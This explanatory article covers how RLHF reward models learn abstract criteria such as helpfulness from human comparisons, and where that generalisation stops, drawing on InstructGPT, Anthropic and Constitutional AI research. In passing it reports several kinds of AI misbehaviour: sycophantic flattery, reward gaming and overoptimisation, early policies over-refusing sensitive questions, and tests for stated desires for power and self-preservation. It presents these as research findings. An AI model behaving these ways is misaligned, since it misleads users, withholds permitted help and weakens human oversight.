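# Why training on human preferences generalises to abstract criteria such as helpfulness and non-toxicity, and where that generalisation stops

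## What RLHF trains, and what generalising beyond examples means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and it produces a response by sampling one token after another. In RLHF, people compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT in 2022, then ChatGPT, and developers have since used some form of it to train many well-known assistants.

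RLHF is attractive because it can train an assistant to be helpful and non-toxic, qualities people want but that a program can't check against a correct output. Labelers, the people paid to compare responses, judge only particular responses to particular prompts. Yet the trained model is usually also more helpful and civil on prompts that no labeler saw, and it isn't obvious why.

### Criteria with no correct answer

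*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, includes a sample request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Thousands of different lists would be helpful, but five empty slogans would not, nor would a sound list written in a sneering tone or an essay that never gets to five ideas. Toxicity is similarly hard to define with a list of banned words. A filter that blocks slurs will miss a polite insult and wrongly block a history essay that quotes a slur.

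The usual shorthand for the target, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). They explain the three words briefly and acknowledge that their explanations are loose.

- Helpful means making a clear and concise attempt at the task, asking for missing details, and ideally redirecting an ill-informed request (their example is someone who wants to build a website in assembly language).
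- Honest means accurate and calibrated, so that claims made with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. It also covers honesty about the model's own abilities.
- Harmless means not offensive or discriminatory, whether openly or through subtext, and politely refusing to help with dangerous acts.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness conflict when a user wants help with something harmful. Askell and colleagues concede that all three are somewhat subjective and that what counts as harm varies with people, culture and context. They think honesty is the most objective of the three, and that some of it may be trainable without human input. Helpfulness and harmlessness depend more on human judgement.

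An assistant starts as a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces the name George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a line of what looks like search metadata, and a calendar entry for 2009. It continues the prompt as if it were text on a web page instead of answering it as a question.

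Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrations, which are responses written by people as examples. It raises the probability of each token in a demonstration given the tokens before it. Recipes for language models still begin with this step. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why matching the wording of demonstrations is a poor substitute for training on quality. The training loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to assign probability to every demonstration, including bad ones. And when the model generates text by itself, it continues its own output instead of a person's, which can lower quality. Lambert adds that imitation never shows the model a response it should avoid, whereas a comparison marks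 one of two whole responses as worse.

The benefit of training on rankings rather than examples seems to depend on the criterion. Askell and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters either to imitate good examples or to rank good above bad, then measured how accurately each picked out the better response. On graded tasks such as summary quality, training on rankings was clearly more accurate, and larger models tended to gain more from it. On most pass-or-fail tasks, such as whether Python code passes its tests, the two methods were about equally accurate. Helpfulness is a matter of degree, so these results favour training on rankings for it. However, the experiment tested how well models judge responses and involved no reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about how well they write them.

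### One prompt through the three stages

InstructGPT set the three-stage pattern that Lambert calls canonical. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test, and the career request can serve as an example of the prompts they worked on. The responses below are made up.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate responses that labelers wrote for about 13,000 prompts, such as a decent list of five ideas. After this, it answers requests instead of continuing their text. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

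The next step is to train the reward model. The policy produces several lists for the same request. Suppose one consists of slogans, another of concrete steps (ask for a different project, ring a former colleague), and a third tells the user to be grateful for having a job. A labeler ranks the concrete list first and the scolding one last, and doesn't need to explain why. Each pair in the ranking is a comparison. From comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, the reward model learns to give any response to a prompt a single score. The gap between two responses' scores predicts which one a labeler would pick.

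Reinforcement learning uses that number to train the policy. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a KL penalty discourages large departures from the model the stage began with. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this stage and labeled none of them. The reward model can score answers to a question that no labeler ever read, such as one about dreading Monday meetings. People influence this stage only through the reward model. A team can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, but Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from policies trained only by imitation.

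### From a backflip to an assistant

The method was developed in simulated robotics and video games. Researchers had been training agents on human scores since at least 2008, with a system called TAMER, but later work builds on a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* addresses goals that people can recognise but cannot program or demonstrate. Its best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. People can easily tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. But it is hard to write a formula over positions and velocities that rewards only a good backflip, and hard to demonstrate one, because a person can't easily steer a body so unlike their own.

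The researchers showed an evaluator pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The evaluator could also call a tie or decline to compare the clips, and the researchers dropped the pairs the evaluator declined. They fitted a reward network to the answers while the robot, Hopper, trained against the network's current version. As training continued, the evaluator compared clips of Hopper's newer attempts. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time, Hopper could flip repeatedly and land upright each time.

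The researchers made those 900 judgements themselves and assessed the backflip by watching it, so it shows that the method can work but not how well. To measure performance, they used eight simulated robotics tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the learner. With 700 comparisons per task, mostly from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

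In a first attempt to apply RLHF to summarisation in 2019, labelers and researchers had different ideas of a good summary, and the policy learned the labelers'. Stiennon and colleagues, working with Reddit posts, trained their labelers more closely, until labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time). Labelers judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who read nothing else, and the team collected about 65,000 comparisons. Judges preferred the summaries of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. The references were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, so they did not set an especially high standard. A larger RLHF policy still beat them about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer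 summaries.

Askell and colleagues (2021) widened the target from writing summaries to helping with any text-based task. Ouyang and colleagues adopted their criteria of "helpful, honest and harmless" for InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) carried out the reinforcement learning that Askell and colleagues had left for later. It also raises the concern that the techniques may align models only "on the surface", with harmful tendencies still appearing in subtler contexts.

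### RLHF among other rewards in 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers use that check as the reward. For open-ended work, many now use rubrics. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a set of written criteria for a given prompt. A judge, often another language model, scores the response on each criterion, and a weighted sum of the scores can serve as the reward. A constitution is also a set of written criteria, but it is written once for all prompts, and an AI uses its principles to give feedback that labelers would otherwise provide. Rubrics can be used where a program can't check the answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies a drawback, which is that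 they depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

Developers mostly combine these kinds of reward. The *GLM-5* report (2026) describes a mix of fixed rules (precise, but limited to what a rule can express), learned reward models (efficient and low in noise, but easier for the policy to exploit) and language-model judges (harder to exploit, but noisier). In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), combining a rubric score, an overall score and code checks gave the best training curve, although the test used automatically checkable instructions, which favours code checks. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's eight-stage recipe, ordered roughly by how easily a policy can game the reward. Mathematics and code come early, and RLHF comes last, to shape open-ended quality.

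Recent training still uses human comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model partly on whether its rubrics rank the report people preferred above the one they rejected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes post-training towards a written constitution, but still lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but doesn't give the quantity.

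### Four things "generalise" can mean

The claim that RLHF generalises can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be worthless for another.

New prompts require the least generalisation, because the labelers, the kind of task and the kinds of response are all familiar. The reinforcement learning stage depends on this generalisation, since labelers have judged no responses to its prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tested it by splitting their data by user, so that no customer whose prompts were used for testing had contributed to the training data. Explanations of how a limited set of comparisons can teach a broad concept apply mainly to this case.

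Generalising to new responses is harder because reinforcement learning changes what the policy produces, even on a prompt that labelers know well, and the reward model soon has to score text unlike anything in the comparisons. That text may be better, as when Stiennon and colleagues' policy outperformed the reference summaries, but optimisation can also produce strange behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Claims about overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls, concern generalisation to new responses, as do most claims about reward models that have learned to reward length or some other correlate of quality.

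Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values at large. In an experiment they call preliminary, labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. But these labelers were contractors on the same project and so fairly similar to the first group. The result is little evidence about users from another culture, or about questions on which people disagree.

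Generalisation is most striking when it extends to new kinds of task, including other languages. Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy only on Reddit posts, yet it summarised news articles nearly as well as the human-written reference summaries. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This generalisation failed for Chang and colleagues, who reused an existing open reward model for their last training stage and collected no new labels. They had to leave out instruction-following and agentic prompts because the model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether a response met complex constraints.

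A policy can be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, even when the reward model generalises in all four of these senses. The reward model might correctly predict approval for new prompts, responses, people and tasks, and the policy would still flatter its users if people approve of flattery.

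## How comparisons become a score without a correct answer

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The usual last layer turns the network's internal representation of a text into next-token probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer from their fine-tuned model and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and response. Stiennon and colleagues did the same for summaries and gave the new layer random starting weights. The scores are therefore meaningless until the model is trained on comparisons, although the network beneath the new layer already represents a great deal about language.

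The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing power and partly because training a reward model as large as that policy could be unstable.

### From scores to probabilities

The link between scores and human choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden score and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. For two responses A and B to the same prompt:

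P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of zero gives 0.5, a large positive gap gives a value near 1, and a large negative gap gives a value near 0. Christiano and colleagues compare the score to an Elo rating in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates each player's chance of winning.

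Suppose a user asks what to say to a neighbour whose dog barks all night. Response A is polite and practical. It suggests a friendly opening and a request to bring the dog indoors at bedtime. Response B is polite but evasive, and says that every neighbourhood is different and communication matters. Response C is an insult to shout over the fence. A trained reward model scores them 1.5, 0.5 and −1.

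| Pair | Gap in score | Predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first | Loss if the labeler does | Loss if the labeler picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| B and C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| A and C | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.58 |

The gaps between scores add up. If labelers compare A with B and B with C often enough to estimate both gaps, the model predicts how A would do against C even if nobody compares them directly.

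### Where the correct answer would have gone

The last two columns of the table show the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response))

and training adjusts the network's weights to lower its average over all comparisons. This is the same as making the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under the model. When a labeler picks A over B, training widens the gap between them, and when a labeler picks B, training narrows it. The strength of the push equals the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, so a surprising choice moves the scores more. If 73 labelers in 100 pick A, the pushes cancel out at a gap of 1 (73 pushes of 0.27 one way, 27 pushes of 0.73 the other). The 1.5 and the 0.5 come out of this balancing. No labeler has to supply them.

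Other kinds of training include a correct answer in the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the correct answer is a demonstration, and the loss is −log of its probability. A model that predicts ratings could minimise (r − t)², where t is a labeler's rating, say 6 out of 7, so labelers have to agree on what a 6 is. The comparison loss contains two responses, usually both from a model, and a person only indicates which is better. Neither response has to be right or even good, so comparing B with C is useful for training even though B would make a poor demonstration.

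Labelers can also produce many comparisons at once by ranking several responses. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted (became too closely tuned to its training examples) after a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. Training on all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. It also saved computing power, because the network had to process each response only once.

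*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of a preference but not how strong it is. A gap of 2.5 between the scores of A and C means that about 92% of labelers would choose A. Labelers might split the same way between a response with a spelling mistake and the same response without it, and the gap would again be 2.5, although the difference matters far less. The formula is still used, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents the same loss.

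### What a label contains

The loss doesn't define helpfulness, so the model can learn it only from the labelers' choices. What labelers think they are judging matters a lot, and two early projects handled this quite differently.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links. The researchers spot-checked the workers' writing but didn't filter workers by whether their labels agreed with other people's. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller,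 more carefully checked dataset.

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labelers detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers had to infer what the user wanted and skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The guidance for the final evaluations gave examples of helpfulness, such as answering the question a person meant to ask, not rambling, and not assuming that "football" means the American game. For borderline cases, it told labelers to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. This still relies on their judgement, but it makes two labelers more likely to judge the same thing.

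Agreement rates roughly measure how well this worked, with 50% expected from guessing. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues describe the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, about 63%, as poor. The projects used different prompts and responses, so the instructions alone may not explain the difference.

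These rates limit how accurate a reward model can appear. Even an ideal model that always picks the response most labelers would pick would be marked wrong whenever an individual labeler went against the majority. If two labelers agree on 72.6% of pairs, the ideal model's accuracy would be between 73% and 84%. It would be 73% if labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair (the agreement rate would then be 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.73).

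A reward model that predicts labelers' choices with around 70% accuracy may be nearly as accurate as the labels allow. InstructGPT's reward models were 72.4% accurate for labelers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% accurate for other labelers. If the pairs were similar to those used to measure agreement between labelers, the models could have improved by at most about 11 percentage points on the first group, and perhaps by almost nothing. On news summaries, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues matched labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers matched one another 66.9% of the time.

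It also matters whether the model is uncertain about the right pairs. Bai and colleagues checked this by comparing score gaps with crowdworkers' choices on held-out data. The two matched closely for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. When the gap was 1, workers chose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, as predicted. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. Calibration was worse at high scores, where there was little data.

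Some of a reward model's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested a small open reward model on Anthropic's comparisons and found that it contradicted the labeler on 26% of pairs, even though the comparisons were part of its training data. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which response in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. Ambiguous or mistaken labels would explain this, but so would errors that the two models share, although different organisations trained them separately.

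*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, distinguishes disagreement caused by labelers' mistakes from disagreement on prompts where several responses are valid because users want different things. For example, one person likes a detailed answer that another finds wordy. The Bradley-Terry loss shrinks the gap between the responses' scores in both cases. Two responses may end up with equal scores because labelers don't mind which they get, or because half strongly prefer each. To keep some of this information, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets with several labels per pair, records how the labelers split, and trains models to predict a spread as well as an average score.

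*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that a label may not express a preference at all. If two versions of response A differ only in whether they suggest calling on the neighbour on Saturday or Sunday, a labeler who has to choose will still pick one, and the loss gives that pick the same weight as a choice between A and C. Several methods reduce the problem. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. Bai and colleagues asked workers how strong each preference was and discarded those at the weakest level. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images and other media as well as text, attached written criteria to each comparison. Its labelers, a small group of PhD students, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701 (a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the project discarded 15% of its samples because the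 labelers couldn't reach a consensus, so its data provide little information about contested cases.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one number

A labeler who cares about two criteria has to weigh them before choosing, so the label already reflects that trade-off. Bai and colleagues tried to keep helpfulness and harmlessness apart by collecting a dataset for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful response. For harmlessness, they deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The reward model then learned to score that response lower. The first rounds of collection produced about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

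Reward models trained on only one of these datasets did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would get about half the harmlessness comparisons right. The model trained only on helpfulness scored well below half, so it tended to prefer the wrong response, presumably because a response that helps with a robbery resembles helpful responses to harmless requests.

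A single score can reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness to some extent, since it depends on the prompt as well as the response. An evasive answer can score low when the user asks how to talk to a dog's owner and high when the user asks how to poison the dog. Bai and colleagues suggest that models trained on both datasets may in effect first identify the kind of conversation and then score the response accordingly. Larger models were better at this. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

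So part of the conflict comes from reward models that can't distinguish the two kinds of request, and it shrinks as they improve. The rest remains because some requests are both useful and risky, and somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of help. Bai and colleagues made that decision through their mixture of data, and Ouyang and colleagues made it through their instructions. Those instructions were inconsistent, since labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluation priorities were the ones they really cared about, and say that training on them would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a more recent family of reward models, notes that people weigh helpfulness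 against harmlessness differently and that a single model may not capture this.

At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, a policy might recommend therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A policy can get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that". Being helpful takes more skill, so the helpfulness score rises more slowly.

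Their data collection method made this worse. Red-teamers picked the more harmful response at each turn, and the conversation continued from that response, so it steadily deteriorated. After the first turn, the data contained plenty of examples of what to avoid but no sophisticated replies to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the policy to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they nicknamed "hostage negotiation". They partly achieved this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others ask labelers to choose the better response rather than the more harmful one.

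A small change in score could reverse the predicted preference in the barking-dog example. Suppose harmlessness training added 1.5 to response B's score because a vague reply can't offend anybody. B would then score 2.0 against A's 1.5, and the reward model would predict that people prefer the evasive answer 62% of the time.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even flawless labels for a single criterion would not completely determine the scores. Adding 100 to all three barking-dog scores makes them 101.5, 100.5 and 99, but the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the predicted probabilities and the losses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict identical preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt.

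A score of 1.5 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. If all the responses to a prompt are bad, the least bad still gets the highest score. The comparisons also can't establish whether advice about a dog that scores 1.5 is better than advice about a career that scores 0.8, since labelers never compare responses across prompts. Developers usually shift the scores so that some reference set (human-written demonstrations, for InstructGPT) averages zero, but they shift every score by the same amount, which doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

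In theory, this freedom doesn't harm the policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that reward functions have the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, when training maximises the score minus a KL penalty, as is usual. The policy assigns probabilities to responses to a given prompt, and raising all their scores equally doesn't change which probabilities are best.

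Responses that nobody compared are a bigger problem. Labelers may rank A above B above C by helpfulness, but the same ranking fits a rule that counts practical suggestions and subtracts insults, or one that rewards the word "indoors" and penalises shouting. More comparisons would eliminate both, but not a rule that matches helpfulness on every pair in the dataset and fails elsewhere, because the loss is computed only on those pairs.

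In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of this ambiguity would remain with unlimited data. A reward function is partially identifiable if several versions of it would produce the same data, so that no amount of data can distinguish them. This doesn't matter for a particular use if every version leads to the same behaviour, as when the versions differ only by an amount added to the score of every response to a given prompt.

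Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons can determine the reward for everything that can actually happen, provided that people compare every possible stretch of behaviour many times and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Inconsistent choices help because they reveal the size of the gap in reward between two options. If 73% of labelers choose A over B, the gap must be about 1. If all of them choose A every time, the data give the order but not the size of the gap, and the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. Inconsistency reveals the size of the gap only if it has the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues think that real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

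The ambiguity returns when the learned reward is used in a new setting. For many kinds of data, a reward function can provably fit perfectly in one environment and still take any expected value for actions whose consequences differ in another. The proof covers simplified decision problems with a finite number of situations, and rewards that depend on what an action leads to. It doesn't apply directly to a language model writing a reply, so it can't be used to predict how often a reward model will go wrong on new text. But a real reward model is also trained on only tens of thousands of comparisons, whereas the theorems allow an unlimited number.

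Skalse and colleagues add that if a new environment leads to situations very different from those in the training environment, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some of the rules that fit the data rather than others. The same must be true of a reward model scoring a response unlike any that labelers compared. Helpfulness and a rule about the word "indoors" both fit the comparisons, and which one the network learns depends on what it was like before it was trained on any comparisons.

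## Why limited feedback can teach a broad concept

A reward model is pretrained on an enormous amount of text before it is trained on comparisons. To predict the next line of an argument between neighbours, it helps to represent whether the last line was an insult. Text also continues differently depending on whether a speaker is polite or an answer is on topic, so a network that predicts text well probably represents these qualities in some form. The main explanation for why RLHF generalises to abstract criteria is that comparisons select among concepts the pretrained model already has and set how much each counts towards the score, rather than having to build the concepts themselves.

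If the network already learned to recognize insults in pretraining, preference training would only need to teach it that labelers dislike them. Comparisons on 33,000 prompts, as InstructGPT had, are plenty for that, though they seem far too few to teach a network what an insult is in all its forms.

### A score built from existing features

The explanation is easiest to see in a simplified reward model. Let φ(prompt, response) be a list of numbers, one for each feature that the pretrained network represents, and let w be a list of weights. The score is

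r(prompt, response) = w · φ(prompt, response) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The new last layer of a real reward model computes a sum like this from the network's final activations (the numbers that represent the text inside the network). The simplification is to keep φ fixed, since real training usually adjusts the layers below as well. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted choice becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (φ(A) − φ(B)))

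so only the features on which the two responses differ affect the prediction. Suppose that three features describe the replies about the barking dog, along with a new response D, a curt order to bring the dog indoors at night.

| Response | Practical | Polite | Insulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: polite, practical advice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: polite evasion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: insult | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D: curt order | 1 | 0 | 0 |

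A and B differ only in practicality, so their score gap of 1.0 is the weight on "practical". B and C differ in both politeness and insults, so their gap of 1.5 gives only the difference between those two weights. Labelers might only like politeness (weights of 1.5 on "polite" and 0 on "insulting"), only dislike insults (0 and −1.5), or do some of each. Comparing A with D separates the two weights, because A and D differ only in politeness. If 62% of labelers prefer A, the weight on "polite" is 0.5, so the weight on "insulting" must be −1.

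Three suitable pairs therefore determine three weights, apart from noise in the labels. With 100 labelers judging A against B, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.23, and 400 labelers would halve that error. The labelers don't need to judge the same pair. Comparisons about careers and comparisons about dogs both help to estimate the weight on "insulting", and that weight applies just as well to a question about dreading Monday meetings.

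The number of labels matters less than whether the comparisons vary the relevant features separately. If both responses in every pair are equally accurate, the data give no information about the weight on accuracy. If two features always change together, the data determine only their combined effect, so A, B and C can't separate practical advice from the word "indoors". A response that gives practical advice without the word, such as suggesting a later walk for the dog, would separate them. No choice of weights can reward a quality that φ doesn't represent.

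### What the 2026 bound proves

For linear rewards of this kind, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound how far a policy trained by reinforcement learning on n prompts falls short of the best possible one. They measure quality as expected reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over all the prompts the policy might meet. The shortfall is at most of order n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so using four times as many prompts halves the bound. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of features.

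The proof needs a feature coverage condition. The possible responses to a training prompt differ in their features, and these differences, averaged over the training prompts, cover some directions in feature space and miss others. The condition requires the features of any response to any prompt to lie within the covered directions, except for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. If possible responses to the training prompts never differ in, say, how cautious they are about drug doses, a medical question can violate the condition. Because the condition must hold for every prompt and response, a single unusual request can violate it. Li and colleagues assume the condition and don't show that the features of real language models meet it. It is weaker than requiring the training prompts to cover the entire feature space, which they consider unrealistic because prompts aren't diverse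 enough.

The pretrained-concepts explanation is mainly about estimating w from comparisons, and the theorem leaves out that step. It gives the learner the true reward for responses to the training prompts, so n is the number of prompts, not comparisons, and the result doesn't show how many labels that estimate needs. Earlier theory did study the estimate, but Li and colleagues say it relied on coverage assumptions that rarely hold when there are many features. Because their theorem starts from the true reward, their claim to confirm that RLHF can learn from limited feedback is too strong. They have shown that a correct score can carry over from a limited set of prompts to new ones where the same features matter.

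The bound also gives a rate but doesn't predict actual performance, because its constant can be very large when some features hardly vary in training. For a policy trained by ordinary gradient ascent, the guarantee reaches the same rate only after about n² steps, or nearly a billion for InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts. Li and colleagues checked the rate only in small simulations, with 24 and 32 features. They also warn that assuming a linear reward could make people underestimate alignment errors.

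### Judging from a written principle

If a pretrained model already represents harmlessness, it should be able to pick the more harmless of two responses from a description of harmlessness, without training on harmlessness labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving language models multiple-choice questions built from 438 pairs of responses they had written and ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Larger models did better, and step-by-step reasoning improved their results further. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

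The researchers then used such judgements for training. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, one of which was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. For each pair of responses to a harmful request, they drew a principle at random and asked a pretrained model which response fitted it better. They used the model's probabilities as the label. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. They added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and otherwise followed the same procedure as RLHF.

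Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies more harmless than policies trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Even so, for the new method people had supplied only the principles and a few worked examples of the labelling task, and no harmlessness labels, so most of what the reward model learned about harm must have come from the model that did the labelling.

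The 16 principles mostly describe harm. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, replaced them with nine that differ in wording but refer only to what is good for humanity. Under one of them, the better response is the one that would appeal to a person who deeply loves humanity. The researchers generated 97,706 questions meant to bring out troubling traits, such as a stated desire for power, and had a small assistant write two responses to each. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters chose between them using the general principles.

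For comparison, they trained a "trait" reward model with principles written specifically against five traits: risk-seeking, insistence on having an identity, and stated desires for power, self-preservation, and self-replication. They also relabeled the trait model's questions and responses using the general principles, so that any difference between the resulting reward model and the trait model came from the principles alone.

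On nine sets of test questions about these traits, the general principles worked almost as well as the specific ones for some traits but slightly worse on average. They did badly on self-identity, where the reward models scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that an AI's claim to an identity has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. Specific principles also gave finer control over particular harms.

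The general principles did surprisingly well on harms that they never mention. The researchers tested reward models on 500 comparisons of ordinary harmfulness, and four crowdworkers had agreed on each one. The model trained on the 97,706 general comparisons, whose questions hadn't targeted such harms, was more accurate than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

When Kundu and colleagues used the general comparisons for reinforcement learning, they had to add human comparisons for helpfulness, because without them the policy became evasive after about 250 steps. The policy trained on both was nearly as harmless as one trained on the older constitution, and it expressed less desire for power.

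The researchers trained reward models from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters on the same labels, and the general principles worked well for the nine trait tests only at 175 billion. Smaller models were still reasonably good at recognising ordinary harm. This fits the idea that labels can only select concepts the network can represent. Insults may be easier to represent than a subtle interest in keeping one's options open.

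These experiments reduce the human input to a few sentences but still use around 100,000 comparisons or more. They are better evidence that the labeling model already had a usable concept than that a reward model needs few labels to learn one.

It is also unclear how much of the principle the policies learned. The policies trained on the general principles nearly always answered "No" when asked whether they would say various things about politics, religion or ethics. Kundu and colleagues interpret this as stating no preference, and the policies' longer answers support that interpretation. But a policy that had learned only to disclaim all opinions would also be less likely to say it wants power, and that lesson is much narrower than doing what is good for humanity.

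### What more comparisons add

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, instead trained reward models on as many comparisons as they could find. They took pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. This gave them about 15 million pairs, which they used to train models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

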